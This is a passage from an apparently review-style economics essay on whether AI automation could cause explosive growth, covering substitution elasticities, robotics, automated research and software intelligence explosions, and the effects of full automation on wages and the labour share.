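Computers' share of income is weak evidence for any particular value of σ below one. Suppose that computing power relative to output has grown a hundredfold since 2000 and that computers still do the same tasks. If σ were 0.3, their share of income would have dropped to almost nothing. It actually fell by less than a third, which would imply an elasticity of about 0.93. But Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the smaller fall even if σ is 0.3, because computers have taken over new tasks since then.

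Some critics think σ is well above one where it matters most. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that remote work substitutes easily for on-site work, in which case a huge supply of AI remote workers could raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett 2025* replies that the elasticity we observe today cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. On-site work includes some tasks that remote work can replace, such as many meetings, and others that it can't, such as laying cable. Substitution may therefore look easy until the replaceable tasks run out.

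The same reply is a reason to be less confident that the elasticity is low. Economists estimated it from modest changes in wages and machine prices, at a time when no machine could do most cognitive work. Past data therefore come from the range in which economies with very different elasticities look much alike, as in the first section's table.

### How quickly could the remaining tasks go?

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, accepts much of the model but disputes the speed. If machines can do everything that output requires, no human task is left to hold growth back, so the elasticity no longer matters for human labour. In this view, automation has long been slow because each machine was built for one job. AI systems now learn in ways that carry over from task to task, but Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show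 this.

Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), points out that a worker who does a whole job learns from one part of it how to do another. If machines can do the same, automating the second half of a job should raise productivity more than automating the first half did, and automating two jobs should bring more than twice the benefit of automating one. The gains would then stay small for longer than a simple extrapolation suggests, but later be larger.

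Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several objections to the January draft. In the draft's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but real inventors would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks, because they could charge a high price for relieving them. Coey also doubts the model's assumption that AI would leave the process of finding ideas unchanged.

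In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, machines get better at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks are gross complements, firms put extra capital into the tasks where data are scarce. Those tasks then produce more data, and automation keeps spreading. Bottlenecks still slow growth in this model, but they also lead firms to make the investments that remove them.

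Incentives do not guarantee success, though. In the May slides, Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, and the prospect of replacing drivers has drawn investment ever since. More than 20 years later, people still do most of the driving. Electricity and computers were also slow to change the economy, each taking about 50 years.

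This history is a good reason for caution about any single technology, but it is less informative about a machine that could learn many jobs. Jones and Tonetti allow for a break with the past in the second of their two simulations. They describe the two as extremes and say the truth is likely to be a mixture. Bayesian Investor's forecast lies outside that range because it has machines overtaking people at nearly every economically important task by about 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the computer and software industries automated fastest, yet the computer industry automated only about 4% of its remaining tasks a year. At that rate, halving the tasks left to people would take 17 years.

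### Can firms work around a missing task?

A bottleneck task also matters less if firms can redesign production to do without it. Jones and Tonetti fix the list of tasks but let the methods change. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors. The model treats a new method as an improvement in the machines or workers doing the old task. This covers much reorganisation, but it doesn't let an economy drop a task altogether.

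Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor objects that some of these have little to do with growth, since a mining company, for example, needs electricians but can operate without footballers.

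The objection is right that the model simplifies by combining all tasks into one kind of output, so that a shortage of kindergarten teachers limits the supply of steel as much as a shortage of welders does. If machines could build machines unaided, as in the case described earlier, industry could grow without more teachers or carers. But people buy teaching and care for their own sake, so these services would take up a growing share of consumer spending even if factories did not need them. Living standards would then rise much more slowly than the number of machines.

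Coey raises two other ways around the bottleneck. One is to add "digital workers" to the model as a separate input that firms can accumulate quickly. In a task-based model, however, an AI system that replaces a person at a task already counts as capital. Digital workers would matter if they multiplied much faster than other machines, but they still couldn't do physical tasks without robots.

The model also assumes that either people or machines do all of a task, though they often do it together. An AI system that guides a junior electrician through a repair makes human labour more productive at the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's terms this would raise p, which they found to be about zero in the past and expect to stay low. If AI raised the productivity of people at physical tasks by 3% a year instead of 0.5%, even an economy with permanent weak links would keep growing at 3%. That is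 faster than growth today, though still far from explosive. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than building models that include them.

### How far have robots come?

Most of the work that cognitive AI would leave to people is physical, so how much it would hold growth back depends largely on robots. As of late 2026, robots remain far behind AI systems that work only with text, images or code, and no robot can do the range of manual jobs that an ordinary person can learn.

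The main advance has been in software. *Are Robots the New Chatbots*, from the American think tank Third Way, attributes the recent surge of interest in robots partly to vision-language models. These process images and text together, so a robot can relate a spoken instruction to what its cameras show. Older industrial robots mostly repeated movements an engineer had programmed. Manufacturers now offer humanoid robots for household chores.

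Bayesian Investor argues that software is no longer the main obstacle in robotics. On this account, robots can already learn about as well as people do, given enough data and computing power, and the remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering of motors, joints and hands. The evidence includes two research systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, that learned delicate tasks such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. These demonstrations show that robots can be dexterous, but not that they can work all day in an unfamiliar building at a lower cost than a person. Bayesian Investor also grants that training robots for many particular tasks may still be expensive.

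The market for humanoid robots is also at an early stage. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers in 2025 still wanted them for research or marketing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of the decade, and estimates that Jones's slower simulation implies a date in the 2040s or later. That difference in dates explains most of the gap between their growth forecasts.

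## Would faster growth come mainly from more workers or from more ideas?

AI that replaced workers would let an economy produce more with its existing technology, while AI that replaced researchers would improve that technology. Most forecasts of very fast growth involve both. Calling one of them the main source of growth could mean that it would start first, add the most to measured growth, or be necessary for the acceleration.

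The answer can depend on what "mainly" means, even for the same course of events. Suppose AI systems learned to do most research and designed cheap, capable robots, which then took over the work of electricians, nurses and builders. The automation of research would have come first, the robots' work might account for most of the extra output, and growth could not have taken off without both.

### The case for broad automation

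The heads of leading AI companies often present scientific discovery as one of the greatest benefits of AI. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work would matter more. They accept that AI systems used only for research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. But they think the same systems would add more if firms used them for every kind of work.

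Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that research contributed little to past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they think public research contributed about as much. Research therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. More capital per worker accounts for about half, and much of the rest came from better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

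They also estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. In addition, a company captures only part of the benefit of its own research, so it may earn more by using AI systems for other things.

The one-fifth estimate includes new machines in capital's contribution even when firms bought them because technology had improved. Jones attributes such machines to technology, so TFP makes up 80% of growth in his accounts. If research explains half of TFP growth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, it would account for about 40% of all growth by Jones's method.

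The comparison of labour and research also depends on how many AI systems are available. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so even a small AI workforce could multiply the number of researchers. The next table applies Erdil and Barnett's estimates to AI workforces of different sizes. It assumes that research equipment grows with research staff, that other capital stays fixed, and that the estimates hold for very large changes.

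| AI workforce, compared with all human labour today | Eventual rise in output if all do research | Rise in output if they do ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 3% |
| 100% | 44% | 52% |
| 1,000% | 89% | 322% |

A small AI workforce adds more to output by doing research than by doing other work, but the reverse is true of a large one. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right that broad automation would eventually contribute most to growth, research could still be the best use of the first capable AI systems.

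Measured growth is also an imperfect guide to the value of research. A cure for cancer might add little to GDP compared with its value to patients.

### Is research easier to automate than other work?

Erdil and Barnett do not think that AI systems' skill at mathematics and programming means the systems could replace scientists before shop assistants. They judged that six of the 14 tasks an official American survey lists for medical scientists, such as writing journal articles, require only abstract reasoning. Among the five most important tasks, only one did. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

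Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, a language model, classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and the results were similar. They conclude that an AI system able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. They expect AI to replace much of the ordinary workforce before it takes over research.

The argument is weaker for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. AI researchers also earn so much that even an expensive substitute could be worth using. Their mistakes do relatively little harm, since a failed experiment wastes time and computing power, while a failed operation can kill a patient. AI companies also understand this work better than any other and have detailed records of it to train AI on.

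Trammell and Korinek cite a study that ranked 11 groups of jobs by how much language models could affect them. Scientists and researchers ranked first, and technologists second. A high rank does not mean that AI can do the whole job, but a laboratory could work considerably faster by automating the reasoning and keeping its technicians.

If research were automated first, it could speed up the automation of other work by producing better robots. Hanson, by contrast, expects machines to start replacing workers before they are clever enough for an intelligence explosion.

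### When ideas get harder to find

Whether automated research could itself cause an explosion depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In semi-endogenous growth theory, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so lasting growth needs a growing research effort. A standard version is:

growth of T = c × N^λ / T^β

T is the level of technology, N is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is one, doubling the level of technology halves the rate at which the same number of researchers can improve it.

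For technology to grow at a constant rate, N^λ has to grow as fast as T^β. If research effort grows at rate n, this means:

growth of T = (λ/β) × n

Trammell and Korinek take their estimate of λ/β, about one third, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. At that value, research effort has to increase eightfold for technology to double. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by a third of a per cent a year. If their number stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero.

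### What if machines did only the research?

Suppose machines replaced researchers but production still needed people. If capital and labour are gross complements in production, output is roughly proportional to T × L, technology times the number of workers. Capital grows in line with output, so the number of machines available for research does too. Replacing N with T × L gives:

growth of T = c × L^λ × T^(λ−β)

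Better technology now funds more research, which partly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of workers, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is one third of β, growth slows down. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter, compared with an eighth without automated research.

When the workforce grows, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from (λ/β) × n to:

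n × λ/(β−λ)

If the ratio is one third, automating research alone would raise technology's long-run growth rate from a third of n to half of n. That is a 50% increase, which is far from explosive.

The effect during the transition could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' combined computing power had doubled about every ten months for six years, and at that pace it would grow a thousandfold in just over eight years.

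With λ/β at one third, a thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about ten times as productive as it would otherwise be. Companies would also have room to expand, because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP. Growth could be very fast for a time, even though the feedback would be too weak to sustain it.

How long this would take depends on λ itself, but we can estimate only the ratio from Bloom and his co-authors' data. Both values in the ratio could be high, in which case a large research effort could produce rapid progress, or both could be low, in which case adding researchers would barely speed up research.

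### What if machines did both research and production?

Replacing production workers strengthens the feedback, because each improvement in technology then leads to more capital. Suppose production has the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = T × K^α × L^(1−α)

T now raises the productivity of capital and labour alike, and extra machines raise output even if the workforce is fixed. In the long run capital is proportional to output. With L fixed, K is therefore proportional to T × K^α, and solving for K gives:

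K ∝ T^(1/(1−α))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If machines do the research, research effort grows with K. Putting this into the equation for technology gives:

growth of T ∝ T^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic when this exponent is positive, which requires λ/(1−α) to be greater than β. Rearranging gives:

α > 1 − λ/β

With λ/β at one third, the capital exponent has to exceed two thirds.

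The strength of the whole loop is (λ/β)/(1−α), and growth explodes if this value is above one. It plays the same role as Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model. The table gives its value for three capital exponents and two estimates of λ/β.

| Capital exponent α | Loop strength if λ/β = 1/3 | Loop strength if λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 12 |

An exponent of 0.40 is close to capital's recent share of income in American private business. With that exponent and a λ/β of one third, the loop is much too weak for an explosion. An exponent of 0.95 corresponds to an economy in which machines do all the work and natural resources receive the other 5% of income. The loop is then so strong that even a large error in λ/β would not change the result.

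The higher ratio of three fifths comes from the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu. They argue that as more people went into research, the average researcher became less able, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. AI companies could avoid this problem by running many copies of their best model. At three fifths, an exponent of 0.40 is exactly on the border of a growth explosion, so automated research might cause one even if production stayed much as it is today.

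The next table compares the two kinds of automation using these equations. It shows long-run growth of total output if the workforce and the number of human researchers both grow by 1% a year and λ/β is one third.

| | People do the research | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Production as today (α = 0.40) | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Machines do all production (α = 0.95) | 6.7% | hyperbolic |

The figure for today's economy is low because research effort has grown faster than the workforce. On these assumptions, automating research alone raises growth by less than half, automating production alone more than quadruples it, and growth becomes hyperbolic only if both are automated. Trammell and Korinek find that if the capital exponent were exactly one, automated research would produce hyperbolic growth however quickly ideas got harder to find.

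The table therefore suggests that growth could not accelerate without cheap labour. But it uses one value of λ/β for all technology, and the ratio may be far higher for the technologies that AI depends on.

### Why software and chips may differ

The efficiency of computer chips has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of chip researchers has grown a fifth as quickly. According to Trammell and Korinek, this implies a λ/β of about 5 for chips, if discoveries in other industries did not help. They put the ratio above one for AI software, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability has halved about every year and the number of AI researchers has not grown quite as fast.

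A high ratio for software could allow a software intelligence explosion. In this feedback loop, AI systems improve AI software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. It requires no new chips, factories or robots. If S is the efficiency of the software and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort is proportional to S, so:

growth of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Suppose λ is one and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ/β is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about nine years. If the ratio is 2, this takes less than three and a half years. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and there is no explosion. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to λ/β, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

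Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from the evidence on software progress that a loop in which AI systems improve AI software could overcome diminishing returns. They also consider two obstacles: training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often needs expensive computing power. But better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so automated researchers might keep shortening them.

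The loop can include more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Suppose that doubling research effort eventually yields 0.6 doublings in the efficiency of software and 0.5 in that of chips. Neither sector could produce explosive growth alone. But the number of virtual researchers depends on both, so it rises by 1.1 doublings, which is enough for explosive growth.

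Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite.

This is the strongest challenge to the view that an explosion needs cheap labour throughout the economy. In the simulation, people still do nearly all the work outside software when the acceleration begins. However, the result depends on the assumption that past trends in AI progress show how much research effort alone can achieve.

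### Would experiments hold back software research?

AI companies hired more researchers as their software improved, but they also ran far more experiments. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software were both growing three- to fourfold a year. If the extra experiments caused much of the improvement, adding virtual researchers without adding chips would improve software less than the past trend suggests.

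The size of this reduction depends on the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power. Suppose the two contribute equally to research at first, and the number of researchers then grows without limit while computing power stays fixed. The previous section's formula for tasks that become free gives the largest possible increase in useful research. This is about fivefold if the elasticity is 0.7 and about 500-fold if it is 0.9, and there is no limit if it is one or more.

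Erdil and Barnett use 0.7 as an example and conclude that, with this value, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. But 0.7 is an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, and they know of no good estimate for AI research. They consider a software explosion unlikely but do not rule it out.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also allows more experiments on the same chips, so a fixed supply of chips would not fix the number of experiments. More efficient software would help less if researchers could judge a new method only by trying it on very large models.

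Erdil and Barnett also point out that research has already absorbed much automation, including software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment, without accelerating dramatically. This fits the idea that the tasks still done by humans limit the overall pace of research, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if no human tasks remained. The coding tools available when they wrote in early 2025 were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

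### Could research run short of data?

AI systems learned much of what they can do from text already on the internet. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further large advances may require records of what people learn on the job, such as how an engineer finds a fault in a turbine. An economy produces this information only by building and operating things, so even a vast number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for more of it.

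In that case, useful research would grow with economic output instead of with the number of AI researchers. The equation for automating research alone would apply again, and with a ratio of one third, growth would not explode. More ideas would then depend on more production, which would depend on machines that could do ordinary work.

### How many researchers can work at once?

In the standard equation, technology can advance at any speed if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they cannot do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

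AI research faces similar limits. Many steps in an experiment depend on the results of earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make any single experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that help with such parallel work, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents or an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once.

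Whether research explodes then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

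Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely. AIs doing research can share code and results instantly and start work without years of education. They may also become better at choosing what to study, and companies could give them more varied ways of thinking than a human team has. Today's AI systems are weak on variety, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Trammell and Korinek mention another possible advantage of machines. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas a company could combine its computing power into one very large system. That system might find connections among more ideas than any person can hold in mind. If so, λ would be higher for machines than for people, or β lower, and estimates from human research would understate the feedback.

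Nobody has yet measured how research output changes as the number of AI researchers grows. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing how much progress each makes in a fixed time.

### Would faster research remain profitable?

Even if technology could advance faster, companies might not be willing to fund the research. In models of creative destruction, a company invests in research because a new product gives it a temporary monopoly, which ends when a rival invents something better. If innovation keeps accelerating, these monopolies get shorter until research no longer earns back its cost.

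Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automation slows growth. Innovation in the model takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that companies gain by succeeding at the other stage, so they invest less in that stage and overall progress slows.

The mechanism limits the incentive to do research, not what researchers could discover. It would matter less for government-funded research, or for a company that improves AI systems for its own use and keeps the methods secret. AI may also lower the cost of research so much that a short monopoly is enough to recover it. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason why growth might stay below its technical maximum than as evidence that automated research would have no effect.

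### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

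The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. These sums suggest that the company values faster research highly. They also mean that computing power already limits how much research AI systems can do.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up proportionally. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produced a large majority of the code the company added to its products and made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

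Simple arithmetic illustrates why the effect of automation could stay modest for a long time and then grow quickly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 90% to increase it tenfold. The calculation is crude, because AI that leads a piece of work doesn't necessarily finish it instantly.

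Deciding what to try is among the tasks that remain for people, but AI systems have improved at it too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Tests published in July 2026 gave early evidence that AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but had trouble with other critical parts of the process. The researchers found the same failures when they checked with a second AI model and different supporting software.

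To make such gaps easier to track, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Repeating the ratings over time could show whether AI systems are improving at the hardest tasks or mostly at those they already do fairly well.

The rapid change during 2026 supports the view that AI research will be among the first kinds of work that AI systems largely take over. It does not refute Erdil and Barnett's claim about research jobs in general, because an AI system that could do everything an OpenAI researcher does would still need people or capable robots to prepare tissue samples, run a chemical plant or test a new engine.

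## What would happen to wages and the labour share?

In most models, full automation pushes the labour share towards zero. The effect on pay also depends on output per worker, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If the share fell from 60% to 6% while output per worker rose tenfold, the average wage would not change. If output per worker rose thirtyfold, the average wage would triple, and if it only doubled, the average wage would fall by 80%.

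Partial automation can also lower the labour share without lowering total pay. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model for the United States, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share is a quarter lower. Total pay is therefore about the same as without AI, but wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others.

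Wages also depend on how easily firms can obtain more capital. In the middle scenario, wages in 2030 would be 5.5% higher than without AI if firms could get any amount of capital at today's cost. But the model limits the supply of capital, so part of the gain goes to the owners of capital as a higher return, and wages are only 1.9% higher.

### Can abundant machines raise wages?

Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise, stagnate or fall after full automation. Much depends on how closely machines substitute for people. With the CES function from the first section, the wage is:

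(1−a) × B^ρ × (Y/L)^(1−ρ)

If machines are gross but imperfect substitutes for people, ρ lies between zero and one, and wages rise with output per worker. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is 2, ρ is 0.5 and wages rise with its square root. In the first section's example with this elasticity, a hundredfold increase in capital quadruples wages, even though the labour share drops to 17%. Machines could by then run the economy alone, but wages still rise because people do some things relatively well, and those things become more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful.

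If machines are perfect substitutes for labour, ρ equals one and output drops out of the wage formula. Wages then depend only on B, so they stagnate unless technology makes workers themselves more productive.

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain by specialising, though existing workers who do the same jobs as the newcomers may lose.

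### When capital stops equipping workers

Wages can also fall because machines that work alone attract capital away from the tools that people use. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with an economy that has two ways of making the same goods:

Y = A × M + E^α × (BL)^(1−α)

M is capital in fully automated factories, E is the equipment of human workers, and A is the yearly output of a unit of automated capital. Investors move capital between the two until both earn the same return. When A rises, workers' equipment has to earn more too, so firms keep only the most useful tools. The wage is then proportional to:

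B / A^(α/(1−α))

If α is one third, the exponent on A is one half. If automated factories become four times as productive, equipment per worker falls by seven eighths and wages halve, while total output rises. B would have to grow at least half as fast as A to keep wages from falling.

The earlier model of expensive robots works in a similar way. Once firms build robots, the wage is proportional to T × c^α, where T is TFP and c is the cost of a robot. A 90% fall in that cost lowers wages by 54%, and TFP would have to more than double to offset this. Wages fall by less than the cost of a robot because cheaper robots raise the return on all capital, so the rent for a robot falls by less than its price.

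### When land is scarce

More machines also leave less land and fewer natural resources for each worker. Suppose these fixed inputs receive a constant share f of income and technology improves only the machines. With perfect substitutes, wages then fall as machines multiply. With imperfect substitutes, workers still gain from having more machines around them, and Trammell and Korinek's condition for wages to rise amounts to:

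σ < 1/f

If 5% of income goes to land and resources, wages rise as long as σ between capital and labour is below 20. The next table extends the first section's example, with the starting wage set at 100.

| | Wage with 100 times the capital | Wage with 10,000 times the capital | Labour share with 10,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect substitutes (σ = 2), no scarce land | 400 | 3,400 | 2% |
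| Imperfect substitutes (σ = 2), land share 5% | 348 | 2,390 | 1.9% |
| Perfect substitutes, no scarce land | 100 | 100 | 0.02% |
| Perfect substitutes, land share 5% | 84 | 67 | 0.02% |

The labour share falls almost to zero in all four rows, but the final wage ranges from two thirds of its starting level to 34 times that level.

Scarce land has little effect here because its share of income stays small. If machines and land were gross complements, that share would rise, and wages would eventually fall even when machines are imperfect substitutes for labour.

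General technical progress would not necessarily raise wages if machines were perfect substitutes for workers. People would respond to better technology by building more machines until the return on them was back to normal. Since a worker would do the same work as a fixed number of machines, the wage would return to its old level too.

### The race between automation and capital accumulation

All these results describe an economy that machines can already run. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path towards it. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, the complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some always remain for people. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain's computing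 power is finite, machines eventually do every task.

Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Rapid automation lowers wages once few tasks remain for people, as in the earlier example with 100 workers and 1,000 machines. Capital accumulation raises them by making labour scarce again relative to machines.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In each, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the labour share starts at 66%, and 10% of capital wears out each year. After full automation, a machine produces output worth half its own value each year.

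| Scenario | Pace of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year without end |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

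In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a final wage about 64% below the starting wage.

The size of this fall is much less certain than the pattern of wages rising and then falling. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital can do one worker's job, and in their starting economy such a unit costs about half of what a worker produces in a year. If replacing a worker took four times as much capital, the final wage would be four times as high, which is above its starting level. Trammell and Korinek note that present data cannot distinguish such versions of the model, because they can fit today's economy equally well.

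Wages can also keep rising while the labour share falls towards zero. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to an economy in which machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left for people. People save 56% of output, the long-run rate that the parameters imply.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labour share |
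|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 4% | 8% | 8% | 36% |
| 8% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 16% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Above 18% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. They therefore consider a government that slows automation to this pace from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but output is eventually only a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

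Two extensions change the outlook for wages in opposite directions. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the resource limits how much capital is worth building. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that wages grow rapidly again after collapsing.

### Why compute could cap wages

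Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do any job, including physical work, given enough compute. Compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Machines take over the jobs that are a good use of compute.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if keeping its supply fixed would either stop the economy growing or make the price of that work rise without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, housing people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing with a fixed supply of it while its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests hospitality, arts and crafts, and perhaps academic economics as examples.

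AI would eventually do at least some of the work in every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, the amount of that work would stay fixed while growing compute expanded everything else. Its price would then rise until using compute for it became profitable.

People may still work beside it, but from then on their contribution is to save compute. If a job takes 10^16 operations a second, a worker who does it frees that much compute for something else, which has the same value as 10^16 extra operations a second. The contributions of people and machines therefore add up:

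Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all its workers, and A is output per unit of compute. Any supplementary work that firms leave to people adds a limited amount.

A worker's wage equals A times the compute needed for the job. No firm would pay more, because it could buy the compute instead. The wage stays above zero because compute has other valuable uses. Better software does not necessarily lower wages. If every job needed half as much compute, each unit would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. They would fall only in jobs where the need for compute dropped faster than average.

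People in supplementary jobs earn less than this cap, because otherwise firms would automate their work too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, describes such jobs as not worth the trouble of replacing. People whose jobs survive for this reason have secure work but little prospect of a pay rise.

The labour share cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of workers' brains and Q is that of computers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all of today's computers together. At 10^16 each, four billion workers have a combined 4 × 10^25, or 40,000 times as much as the computers. Once computers reached 10^28, the labour share would be at most about 0.4%, or about 29% if each brain performed 10^18 operations a second.

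Compute would have to double about 23 times to grow from 10^21 to 10^28, which would take roughly 19 years at the recent pace for Nvidia chips of one doubling every ten months. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that compute can keep growing exponentially, because progress in chips has slowed.

In Restrepo's model, the cap on wages can rise when AI also does research, because better technology multiplies the output of both people and machines. If each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard (β = 3), and compute grows by 30% a year, wages eventually grow by 10% a year and output by 40%, so the labour share still goes to zero.

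### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they were before any automation, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they choose not to, they must be earning at least as much in the economy with AI.

This works only if the zone needs nothing that the AI economy also uses. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails for wages if both need land or another scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with machines for it. Ordinary equipment raises the same problem. In Trammell and Korinek's model with two ways of making goods, wages fall even without scarce land, because workers' tools must earn as high a return as automated factories.

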